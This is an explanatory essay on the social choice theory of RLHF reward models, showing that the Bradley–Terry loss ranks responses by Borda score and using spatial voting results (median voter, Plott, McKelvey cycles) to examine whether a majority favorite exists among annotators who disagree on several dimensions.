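# What a single scalar reward trained on heterogeneous multidimensional preferences optimizes

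## What is being asked when many people's preferences train one reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A second model learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single number, its reward, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF covers much of what no program can check, such as style, tone and length.

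Reasonable people also differ on those matters, and a single reward has to combine their preferences somehow. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, deals with that problem. One branch, the spatial theory of voting, covers options that vary along several dimensions. We can use it to ask what kind of collective choice the highest-reward answer is, and whether that choice is coherent.

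### How comparisons become a reward

OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the pattern, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and sample several responses from it to the same prompt. Annotators then compare those responses, and their comparisons train the reward. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

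Next, developers fit the reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(y), for response y. The standard loss, the Bradley–Terry loss, sets the chance that a person prefers y to another response z at σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the recorded comparisons as closely as possible.

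In the last step, reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward high-reward responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The penalty keeps the trained model from always outputting the top-scoring response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the idealized solution, in which the new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr(y)), where β grows as the penalty weakens. As β grows, probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward, so it matters which response that is.

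Developers now also use AI models to make some of the comparisons that humans used to make. Lambert notes that the proportion is unknown for the latest models. This mostly moves the problem, because people still have to agree on any written principles the AI judge follows.

### Votes or noisy readings

Fitting one reward makes sense if there is one thing to measure. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) points out that RLHF methods assume a true reward function that people's judgments reflect, up to noise. On that assumption, annotators split two to one between responses y and z because each has some chance of misjudging, and adding annotators averages out the errors. But the same split could arise because two thirds of annotators would pick y every time and one third would pick z every time. Adding annotators would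 then measure the split more precisely without showing which group is right, because neither group has made a mistake.

Pooled data cannot separate these cases. The pooled win rate P(y≻z), the share of all annotators' judgments that favor y over z, is 2/3 in either case. Agreement rates cannot separate them either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That rate would result if every annotator independently picked the worse response 16% of the time, but also if 84% of annotators consistently disagreed with the other 16%.

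Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the comparison but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that training with the standard loss then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, even if nobody intended to hold a vote.

Evidence on real annotators mostly favors the voting interpretation. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs), in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Setting aside pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples by hand to find the reasons. Length came up in 38% and 44% of the disagreements, and preferring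 a shorter answer is a matter of taste rather than a mistake. One pair, for example, had a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Errors and degenerate outputs came up in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements. These percentages are rough because the samples were small and the readers agreed only moderately on the causes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations are not preferences. They draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In their experiments, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, with one taking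 "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

How much this weakens the voting analysis depends on the form of the inconsistency. Suppose a fraction q of judgments are coin flips. The pooled win rate becomes (1 − q)P(y≻z) + q/2. Every rate moves toward one half, but every majority stays a majority and the ranking by average win rate doesn't change. Ghafouri and colleagues find, however, that the inconsistency is biased in particular directions, which can change which response wins. Results about voting therefore apply to the stable part of annotators' disagreement, and real comparisons also contain an unknown share of unstable judgments.

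### Winners, cycles and agendas

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called J, K and L. This example is enough to define the main terms.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | J | K | L |
| 4 | J | L | K |
| 9 | K | L | J |
| 4 | L | J | K |
| 2 | L | K | J |

A *majority winner*, also called a Condorcet winner, is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. There is none here, because each option loses to another: J beats K by 12 to 11, K beats L by 13 to 10, and L beats J by 15 to 8. These defeats form a loop, called a *majority cycle*, even though every voter's ranking is consistent.

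The *agenda* is the set of options being compared and, when votes are held in sequence, the order of comparison. Whoever sets the order for J, K and L picks the winner. If J meets K first and the winner meets L, then L wins. If K meets L first, J wins, and if J meets L first, K wins.

An option's *Borda score* is its average pooled win rate against options drawn from the *comparison distribution* D, the distribution that supplies the responses shown to annotators. (An option drawn against itself counts as a tie.) If D draws the three options equally often, L scores 0.529, K 0.514 and J 0.457, so L comes first. Reward training has no sequence of votes, but D can affect which option wins, as an agenda can. If D instead draws L half the time, and J and K a quarter of the time each, K scores 0.527 and L 0.522. The voters' preferences are the same, but K now comes first because it beats L and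 meets it more often.

### How reward training differs from an election

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) describe three differences between elections and RLHF. First, an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can generate unlimited responses, of which annotators judge only a sample. Second, social choice theory often assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates, but each annotator judges only a few pairs, with no guarantee about which annotators judge which pairs. Third, an election only has to produce a winner, whereas a reward model must score any response, including responses that nobody has compared.

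The candidates also come from the model in training. Lambert reports that developers get better results from comparisons of responses by the current family of models than from comparisons of other models' responses. D is therefore partly a by-product of training and shifts as the model changes. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the gap as geometric, because candidates in an election are separate items while a model's outputs fill a vast, structured space. A theory of three named options applies to little of that space without some account of how the responses relate to each other.

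### Responses as points in a space

The spatial model supplies one. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces its formal version to the economist Duncan Black's work on committees in 1948. For a fixed prompt, each possible response is a point in a *response space* of d dimensions, one axis for each quality people care about. Each annotator i has an *ideal point* xᵢ, the response that annotator likes best. The utility of response y to annotator i is minus the squared distance between the two:

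uᵢ(y) = −‖y − xᵢ‖²

Annotators with such *Euclidean preferences* prefer whichever of two responses is nearer to their ideal point. The line that cuts the segment from y to z in half at a right angle (a plane, in three dimensions) separates the ideal points of annotators who vote for y from those of annotators who vote for z. Any other utility that falls with distance would produce the same votes. Squaring the distance matters only when someone adds up utilities across people.

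In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to reward learning, borrowing it from the psychologist Clyde Coombs. Because distance in a language model's internal representation may not match people's sense of which responses are alike, they first learn a transformation of that representation. Dai and Fleisig instead model a response's value to a person as a weighted sum of its features. In their model, a person who likes length always wants more of it, whereas an ideal-point model can represent someone who prefers a particular length.

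Suppose three equal groups of annotators judge replies to one prompt, such as a request for comments on a cover letter. Replies vary in bluntness (the horizontal axis) and length (the vertical axis). One group's ideal reply is gentle and short, at A = (0,0). Another's is blunt and short, at B = (12,0). The third's is gentle and long, at C = (0,9). Each group ranks these three replies by their squared distance from its own ideal, closest first.

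| Group | To A | To B | To C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point A | 0 | 144 | 81 | A, C, B |
| Ideal point B | 144 | 0 | 225 | B, A, C |
| Ideal point C | 81 | 225 | 0 | C, A, B |

If annotators compare only these three responses, A beats B and C by two groups to one, and C beats B by the same margin, so the majority ranking is A, C, B. If the three are drawn equally often, the Borda scores are 0.61 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.39 for B, so Borda also ranks A first.

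### Three tests of a coherent choice

The response with the highest reward has a good claim to be the group's choice if it beats every other response in the space by majority, including those that annotators never compared. A fails this test because two of the three groups prefer the response (4,3), which is somewhat blunter and longer. That response is closer to B than A is (squared distance 73 against 144) and closer to C (52 against 81). With two or more dimensions, usually no response passes.

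Another standard is average utility. Under squared distances, the *average-utility optimum* is the mean of the ideal points, which here is (4,3). Average utility is −50 there and −75 at A. Adding utilities across people assumes that a unit of squared distance matters equally to every group, which votes or other comparisons alone cannot establish.

The remaining test is stability, which requires the same response to rank first whichever responses were compared, as long as the annotators and their ideal points stay the same. Borda count failed this test in the case of J, K and L. A developer can defend a majority winner or an average-utility optimum by pointing to what annotators want. But if the top response changes with D, it depends partly on what the model happened to generate, which no annotator has a view on. Stability is not enough by itself, because a rule that always chose the shortest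 response would also be stable.

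## What does the Bradley–Terry loss do with conflicting comparisons?

If annotators compare only two responses, the Bradley–Terry loss can fit any level of disagreement exactly. Suppose two thirds of judgments favor y over z. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that y is preferred, σ(r(y) − r(z)), is also 2/3, which happens when r(y) exceeds r(z) by log 2, or about 0.69.

With three responses, there are three win rates to match but only two independent gaps in reward. In the cover-letter example, A beats C, C beats B, and A beats B, each by two groups to one. To match the first two win rates, A's reward must exceed C's by 0.69, and C's must exceed B's by the same amount. A's reward would then exceed B's by 1.39, which predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to B, but only 67% do. No set of rewards matches all three rates. If D draws the three pairs equally often, the best fit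 puts A 0.47 above C and C 0.47 above B.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 67% | 61% |
| C over B | 67% | 61% |
| A over B | 67% | 72% |

Every fitted rate is wrong, but the errors cancel for each response, so its average win rate is the same in both columns (67% for A, 50% for C and 33% for B). This cancellation is general, and it is why the rewards rank responses by Borda score.

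### Why the rewards follow the Borda order

Suppose D can produce a finite number of responses, training draws both members of each pair independently from D, and the supply of annotators' judgments is unlimited. Suppose also that training can set each r(y) freely. The loss is then

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y≻z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where D(y) is the probability that D produces y. To minimize it, consider how the loss changes as r(y) changes. For one opponent z, let g = r(y) − r(z). The pair appears in the sum twice, once in each order, and contributes D(y)D(z) times

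−P(y≻z) log σ(g) − (1 − P(y≻z)) log σ(−g)

The derivative of log σ(g) is 1 − σ(g), and the derivative of log σ(−g) is −σ(g). The derivative of the whole expression therefore simplifies to σ(g) − P(y≻z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Adding up over all opponents gives

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)]

At a minimum this is zero for every response, so

Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z) P(y≻z) = Borda(y)

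The left side is the average win rate that the rewards predict for y, and the right side is its actual average win rate.

Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)), the predicted average win rate of a response with reward t. The function f is the same for every response, and it strictly increases with t because σ does. The equation above becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)), so the rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, with the same ties.

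Halpern and colleagues give this proof. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the loss is convex, so any rewards that satisfy the equation minimize it. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the differences between rewards.

If annotators were giving noisy readings of one true reward, and the noise had the logistic form the model assumes, the fit would recover that reward. The Borda order would then be the true order whatever D was. D can affect the order only when the win rates don't fit the model, as with A, B and C.

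### What the result requires

With a finite dataset, the recorded win rates replace the preference probabilities P. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the rewards rank responses by their recorded wins and losses. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result for sports teams that play a balanced schedule.

The proof assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. In a real reward model, which is a neural network, changing the reward of one response also changes the rewards of similar ones.

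**Independent pairs.** The function f is the same for every response only because the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, so every response is compared against the same mix of others. For the 23 voters and options J, K and L from earlier, the Borda order is L, K, J when D draws the three equally often. If annotators compare J with K and K with L, but never J with L, the rewards can match both win rates exactly. J's reward is then 0.09 above K's, and K's is 0.26 above L's, which reverses the Borda order. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT comes close to independent pairs, because the company sampled several responses from a model and used every pair among them. A developer who compared a new model's responses only with an old model's would be further from independence.

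If a response wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so no finite reward is optimal, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite solution exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that beats one in the other group at least once. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes one remedy, adding a small number to every count of wins. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* instead ranks teams by the share of games they would be expected to win against all the others, which stays well defined when the scores do not.

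Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss, which guarantees a single finite minimum. They assume that all pairs are equally likely, in which case the rewards still rank responses by Borda score. If D makes some pairs more likely than others, the penalty shrinks the rewards of rarely drawn responses more and can change the order, although this is unlikely with a small λ unless Borda scores are close.

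The theorem only constrains the rewards of responses that D can produce, because r(y) does not appear in the loss if D never produces y. For instance, if annotators only compare A, B and C, the theorem implies that A gets the highest reward of the three. But the reward of (4,3), which two of the three groups prefer to A, depends on how the network generalizes.

### From chess tournaments to hidden context

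Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 as a way to rate players in chess tournaments. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual average win rates to Zermelo's paper, and say that Bradley and Terry, and also Ford, later rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley, Terry and Ford all assumed that the model was correct and that each player had a true strength. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues' *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009) with stating the result in nearly its present form.

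Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute conflicting comparisons to *hidden context*, which includes more than the annotator's identity. If u(y,h) is the utility of response y in context h, then P(y≻z) is the probability, over contexts, that u(y,h) exceeds u(z,h), with ties counting half. The proof of the Borda result uses only P, so the result holds whatever h stands for.

For example, h can be the objective the annotator was judging, when a dataset mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It can be a fact visible to the annotator but not the model, such as the date. It can also be the annotator's momentary mistakes, so the theorem applies whether conflicting comparisons are votes or noisy readings.

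Their main example is a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Income affects their comparisons, but the reward model has no access to it, so the trained assistant mentions the grants less often to everyone.

### A majority favorite that loses

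With only two responses, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, but with three it can differ. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

Blue is the majority winner, because it beats both red and green by three to two. It is even the first choice of most of the group. For the Borda count, each person gives a color one point for every color ranked below it:

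| Color | From the two red supporters | From the three blue supporters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When D draws the colors equally often, red gets the highest fitted reward at 1.55, followed by blue at 1.24 and green at 0. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when the true figure is 40%. It offsets this overestimate by predicting that only 82% prefer red to green, when everyone does.

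Without green, blue would win. Green changes the result even though nobody ranks it first and everyone prefers red to it. The two red supporters rank green between red and blue, so each adds two steps to red's lead over blue, for a total of four. The three blue supporters rank nothing between blue and red, so each takes away one step, for a total of three. Borda count in effect uses green's position to measure how strongly people prefer red to blue or blue to red. That measurement depends on how often D draws green, and red finishes first only if D does so more than a fifth of the time.

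Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red a counterintuitive choice, since most people want blue. Halpern and colleagues describe an argument for red, that Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over those that divide people. In this example, nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues also note the usual criticism that Borda count can favor bland responses over distinctive ones. The defense depends on how well the rankings measure strength of preference. If green were a poor response that a model happened to generate, its place in two people's rankings would be weak evidence that they care more about red than the others care about blue.

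Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three blue supporters claimed to prefer green to red, the totals would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win. Annotators would need some idea of how others were voting to do this reliably.

### Training on majority labels

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss. If several people judge each pair, the developer can keep only the majority's verdict, which turns each P(y≻z) above one half into 1 and each one below into 0. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's judgments as noise.

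The same proof then applies with these new values, and a response's score becomes the share of opponents it beats by majority. If D draws the responses equally often, the resulting ranking follows *Copeland's rule*, which orders options by the number of majority contests they win. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes this change as a deliberate improvement. In the color example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first.

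Their proof has a gap because it sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which requires a finite minimum. When a majority winner exists, its label is 1 against every opponent, so its optimal reward is infinite. The proof therefore fails in the case where the rule is supposed to help. Adding the penalty (λ/2) Σ r(y)² to the loss fixes this by making the minimum finite while preserving the order by contests won.

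Copeland's rule has the advantage of stability, because a response that wins a majority against every other response D can produce scores highest however often D draws each of them. But this guarantee covers only the responses being compared. Among A, B and C, Copeland's rule ranks A first, as Borda count does, even though (4,3), which is outside the comparison, beats A. The rule also ignores the size of each majority. J, K and L each win one contest, so they tie if D draws them equally often, although their margins range from 12–11 to 15–8. If D draws them unequally, the draw frequencies break the tie.

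These results again assume that each response's score can be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, no rule based only on the majority's choice in each comparison can guarantee that one response ranks above another whenever everyone prefers the first.

### One annotator per pair

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary reward training already respects majorities in practice. Their assumption is that, for any two distinct responses to a prompt, exactly one annotator compares them. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and even one annotator's judgments may form a cycle. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so Borda count and Copeland's rule coincide. If some response wins all its comparisons, the reward ranks it first, and if the comparisons form a consistent ranking, the reward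 reproduces it. (The proof has the same gap, and the same penalty closes it.)

When each pair is judged only once, the "majority" for that pair is one person. Suppose a member of the group of five is chosen at random, separately for each pair of colors, to judge that pair. Red beats blue with probability 2/5 and always beats green, so red wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. Blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 3/5 × 3/5, or 36%. The remaining 24% of the time, the three judgments form a cycle and all three colors get the same reward. Red is therefore slightly more likely than blue to get the highest reward, even though a majority of the group prefers blue to each of the other colors. If one randomly chosen person judges all three pairs, the reward reproduces that person's ranking, which puts blue first 60% of the time.

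The assumption that only one annotator judges each pair is plausible, since a second judgment of every pair would double the cost, but several people judged each pair in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. The requirement that someone compares every pair can only hold within the small set of responses sampled for a prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) omits this requirement when it restates the result, keeping only the single-annotator condition.

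A larger problem is that a reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose the color question appears in a thousand slightly different wordings, with one randomly chosen annotator for each pair in each wording. A network that gives each color the same reward across all the wordings fits the pooled win rates, which are close to 40% for red over blue and 100% for red over green, so it again ranks red first. The assumption about labeling keeps the majority winner first only if the network treats each prompt separately, and a reward model that did so would be useless for new prompts.

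Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of developers' limited budgets. They recommend that developers who can afford several judgments per pair use majority labels.

### From the reward to the language model

The penalty for straying from the starting model also affects which response the trained model favors. For a fixed prompt, reinforcement learning chooses the probabilities π(y) to maximize

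Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_base(y))

where π_base is the starting model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_base. At the maximum, r(y) − (1/β) log(π(y)/π_base(y)) must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Rearranging gives the formula from the previous section:

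π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(βr(y))

The ratio π(y)/π_base(y) therefore increases with r(y), and so with the Borda score. The Borda winner's probability grows by the largest factor, but the winner may not become the most likely response.

Suppose the starting model answers blue 60% of the time, red 30% and green 10%, and we train it with the rewards from the color example. With β = 1, the trained model answers blue 58% of the time, red 39% and green 3%, so red gains the most but blue is still ahead. With β = 5, red rises to 70% and blue falls to 30%. Red overtakes blue at a β of about 2.3, so a reward gap of only 0.31 can change which answer is most common if the penalty is weak enough.

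However, a strong penalty does not reliably recover the majority's choice. Blue stays ahead at β = 1 only because the starting model already favored it, and a starting model that favored green would keep producing green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe the penalized model as a midpoint between a pretrained model, which is not guaranteed to be aligned, and one that always gives the answer with the highest average win rate.

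## Does the majority have a favorite response when people disagree on several dimensions?

If responses vary in only one quality, the majority always has a favorite. Suppose an odd number of annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers whichever of two replies is nearer to their ideal length. The majority's favorite is then the median ideal length, m. Any longer response loses to m because the annotator at m and everyone who wants something shorter prefer m, and together they are more than half. Any shorter response loses because the annotator at m and everyone who wants something longer are also more than half.

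This is the *median voter theorem*. According to *A two-player voting game in Euclidean space* (Stylianou, 2025), the economist Harold Hotelling observed a version of it in 1929, and Black stated it formally in 1948. Black assumed only *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each person likes options less the further they lie from that person's favorite in either direction. Such preferences also rule out majority cycles, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) explains. With Euclidean preferences, the response nearer to m wins any vote between two responses, because m and a majority of the annotators are on its side of the midpoint. The majority therefore ranks all responses by their distance from m, so there can be no cycle.

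In the cover-letter example, the three groups want lengths of 0, 0 and 9. If length were all that mattered, the majority winner would have length 0, even if the third group wanted 90. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, notes that the theorem's argument still works however the ideal points move, since there is always a median.

### Each pair of responses has its own median

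In a plane, the perpendicular bisector between two responses y and z still divides their supporters. Only an ideal point's position in the direction from y to z matters, so each vote is one-dimensional. If we project all the ideal points onto the line through y and z, the response nearer the median projection wins. But another pair of responses usually lies on a different line, with a different median.

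A *median line* has at most half of the ideal points strictly on either side. With an odd number of annotators, each direction has exactly one median line. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use these lines to test for a majority winner. Suppose a response y is not on some median line, and let y′ be the nearest point on that line. The perpendicular bisector of the segment from y to y′ is parallel to the median line and lies between it and y. Annotators whose ideal points are on or beyond the median line therefore prefer y′, and they are a majority. So a majority winner must lie on every median line.

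The converse also holds. If y lies on every median line, then for any rival z, the median line perpendicular to the direction from y to z passes through y. Everyone on that line or on the side away from z prefers y.

In the cover-letter example, the lines through the three sides of triangle ABC are all median lines, because each has two groups on it and only one off it. The three lines have no point in common, so there is no majority winner. For example, A is not on the line through B and C, and groups B and C both prefer the nearest point on that line, (4.32, 5.76), to A. Any three groups, equal or not, have no majority winner if their ideal points are not on one line and each group is less than half of the total.

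With more than two dimensions, the test is the same except that planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents replace the lines. Stylianou proves that there is at most one majority winner unless all the ideal points lie on a single line, and gives a fast algorithm that finds the winner or shows that none exists.

### When disagreement balances out

In 1967, the economist Charles Plott worked out how the ideal points must be arranged for the majority to have a favorite response. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) states the result for a finite number of voters with differentiable utilities, at most one of whom has an ideal point at y. No response near y beats it if and only if the other voters form pairs who want to move away from y in exactly opposite directions. With Euclidean preferences, this means that each pair's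 ideal points lie on a line through y, on opposite sides of it but not necessarily at equal distances.

The limit of one ideal point at y matters because a cluster of annotators there can make up for a lack of symmetry elsewhere. Suppose we add a fourth group to the cover-letter example, with ideal reply (4,3). Any line through (4,3) has at most two of the three original groups strictly on one side. If the original groups are equal in size and the new group is more than a quarter of all annotators, any two original groups together make up less than half. The response (4,3) then beats every other response, even though the ideal points are not symmetric around it.

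Morris DeGroot, Otto Davis and Melvin Hinich gave a condition in 1972 that covers such clusters. For Euclidean preferences, a response is unbeaten if and only if it is a *total median*, meaning that every line through it has at most half of the ideal points strictly on each side. The condition also applies to continuous distributions of ideal points.

A multivariate normal distribution of ideal points satisfies this condition. If its mean is μ, the projection of the ideal points onto any direction u is normal with mean u·μ, which is also its median. Every line through μ therefore divides the annotators in half, even if the qualities are correlated or people disagree more about one than another. As in one dimension, the majority prefers whichever response is nearer to μ, so there are no cycles. A response one standard deviation from μ, measured along the line between them, loses to μ by 69%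 to 31%. The majority's favorite, μ, also maximizes average utility.

With a finite number of annotators, the balance is fragile. Saari gives an example with five voters, one at the center and the others in opposite pairs around it, where moving one voter slightly removes the winner. Suppose that four annotators have ideal points 10 units north, south, east and west of a fifth annotator's. The central point wins. If the eastern annotator's ideal point moves 1 unit north, the center loses 3–2 to a response about half a unit north and very slightly west of it. There is no longer an exact winner, but every response that beats the center is less than 1 unit from it. The absence of a winner therefore does not by itself show how arbitrary the choice is.

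Saari also shows that, with an odd number of voters, an unbeaten response can stay unbeaten after small changes in preferences only in one dimension. With an even number, this can also happen in two dimensions, partly because a tied vote does not count as a defeat.

### A cycle around the average

Without a majority winner, every response loses to some other response, and the defeats can form a cycle. Three replies to the cover-letter prompt serve as an example: M = (4,3), the mean of the ideal points; P = (0,3), which is gentler; and Q = (2,0), which is shorter than both and only a little blunt. Their squared distances from the three ideal points are as follows.

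| Group | To M | To P | To Q | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point A | 25 | 9 | 4 | Q, P, M |
| Ideal point B | 73 | 153 | 100 | M, Q, P |
| Ideal point C | 52 | 36 | 85 | P, M, Q |

M loses to P because groups A and C are both nearer to P. P loses to Q because groups A and B are nearer to Q. Q then loses to M, which groups B and C prefer. Each vote is two groups to one. (Each reply also has one win and one loss, so if D draws them equally often, they tie on Borda score.)

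M has the highest average utility, at −50, compared with −63 for Q and −66 for P. It still loses to P because groups A and C each gain 16 from the switch, while group B loses 80 but has only one vote. If we trust squared distance as a measure of how much people care, the majority is wrong to choose P over M. Without that assumption, the three votes give us no reason to favor any of these replies over the others.

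### From any response to any other

The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles in the eighteenth century. Palfrey recalls in the memoir *Richard Drummond McKelvey* that they long seemed more of a curiosity than a fundamental result. McKelvey (1976) showed that they are pervasive in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. His theorem covers three or more voters choosing among points in two or more dimensions, where each voter prefers points closer, in Euclidean distance, to their own ideal point. If every point loses to some other point by majority vote, then a finite series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, with each new point beating the one before.

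In the cover-letter example, the proof's method starts with the current response and one side of the triangle, extended into a line. The two groups on that line are equally far from the current response and its mirror image across the line. They therefore prefer any point between the two to the current response, including one just short of the mirror image. Here are five such votes, starting from M.

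| Response | Groups in favor | Squared distance to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,3) | (start) | 25 | 73 | 52 |
| (4,−2) | A and B | 20 | 68 | 137 |
| (11,8) | B and C | 185 | 65 | 122 |
| (−10,8) | A and C | 164 | 548 | 101 |
| (−10,−7) | A and B | 149 | 533 | 356 |
| (12,23) | B and C | 673 | 529 | 340 |

(Negative values mean that a reply is even gentler or shorter than group A wants.) At each step, two groups gain between 3 and 21, while the third loses between 85 and 524. Different groups lose in turn, and by the third vote every group is worse off than at the start. By the fifth vote, the annotators have replaced a moderate reply with a very long, blunt one that they all dislike.

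Repeated votes can move the response arbitrarily far from all three groups. The point (3,3) is 3 units from each side of the triangle. Wherever the current response is, at least one of the lines through those sides has the response on the same side as (3,3) and at least 3 units away. Reflecting the response across that line increases its squared distance from (3,3) by 12 times its distance from the line, which is at least 36. Stopping slightly short of the mirror image reduces that increase by an amount we can make as small as we like.

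Everyone prefers the setter's intended destination to a point that is far enough away, so the destination wins the last vote unanimously. At (12,23), all three groups would rather have any of A, B or C. An agenda setter from group B could therefore start from M and finish at B in six votes, and a setter from group A or C could use the same first five votes to finish at A or C. The final choice depends on the setter's preferences, while the annotators' preferences only affect which route the setter has to take.

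According to Feld and colleagues, the setter has to know everyone's preferences and be free to propose as many alternatives as necessary, however far apart they are. Voters have to vote sincerely and notice very small improvements. It is reasonable to assume that annotators vote sincerely when they see one pair at a time and don't know what comes next, but less safe to assume that they notice small improvements. In the second vote above, group B's distance falls only from 8.25 to 8.06, and if its annotators can't tell the difference, their votes are close to random.

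Reward training has no such agenda setter, but development can still involve a sequence of votes. Suppose a developer replaces its model whenever most annotators prefer the new version's responses. Every new version could win its vote, and the last could still be worse for everyone than the first. The theorem proves only that such a sequence exists, not that ordinary training would produce one, and the example needed large jumps in carefully chosen directions. But a run of wins can't rule out this kind of decline, so the developer should also compare new versions with much older ones.

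### How general the result is

McKelvey's first theorem assumes that people judge text by Euclidean distance, which is a strong assumption. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) assumes only that utilities are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. We can treat each group in the example as a single voter. Under these conditions, a sequence of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other, and McKelvey notes that the reachable points include some that everyone likes less than some alternative.

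The political scientist Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to differentiable utilities, and gave conditions under which the chain can be a continuous path, with no large jumps. Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, gives the number of dimensions at which instability sets in for almost all smooth preferences:

| | Odd number of voters | Even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
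| No unbeaten point | 2 or more | 3 or more |
| Cycles throughout the space | 3 or more | 4 or more |
| A majority path between any two points | 4 or more | 5 or more |

Saari reports that the economist Jeffrey Banks later found an error in the proofs by Schofield, and by McKelvey and Schofield, about when unbeaten points exist under a family of voting rules that includes majority rule. Saari's corrected bounds agree with the first row of the table. In any case, responses to an open-ended prompt could easily differ on five dimensions that people care about, such as length, tone, detail, caution and formality. The exceptions are balanced populations like the normal one. "Almost all" excludes them because a small change in a few people's preferences can upset the balance.

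### Voting on one dimension at a time

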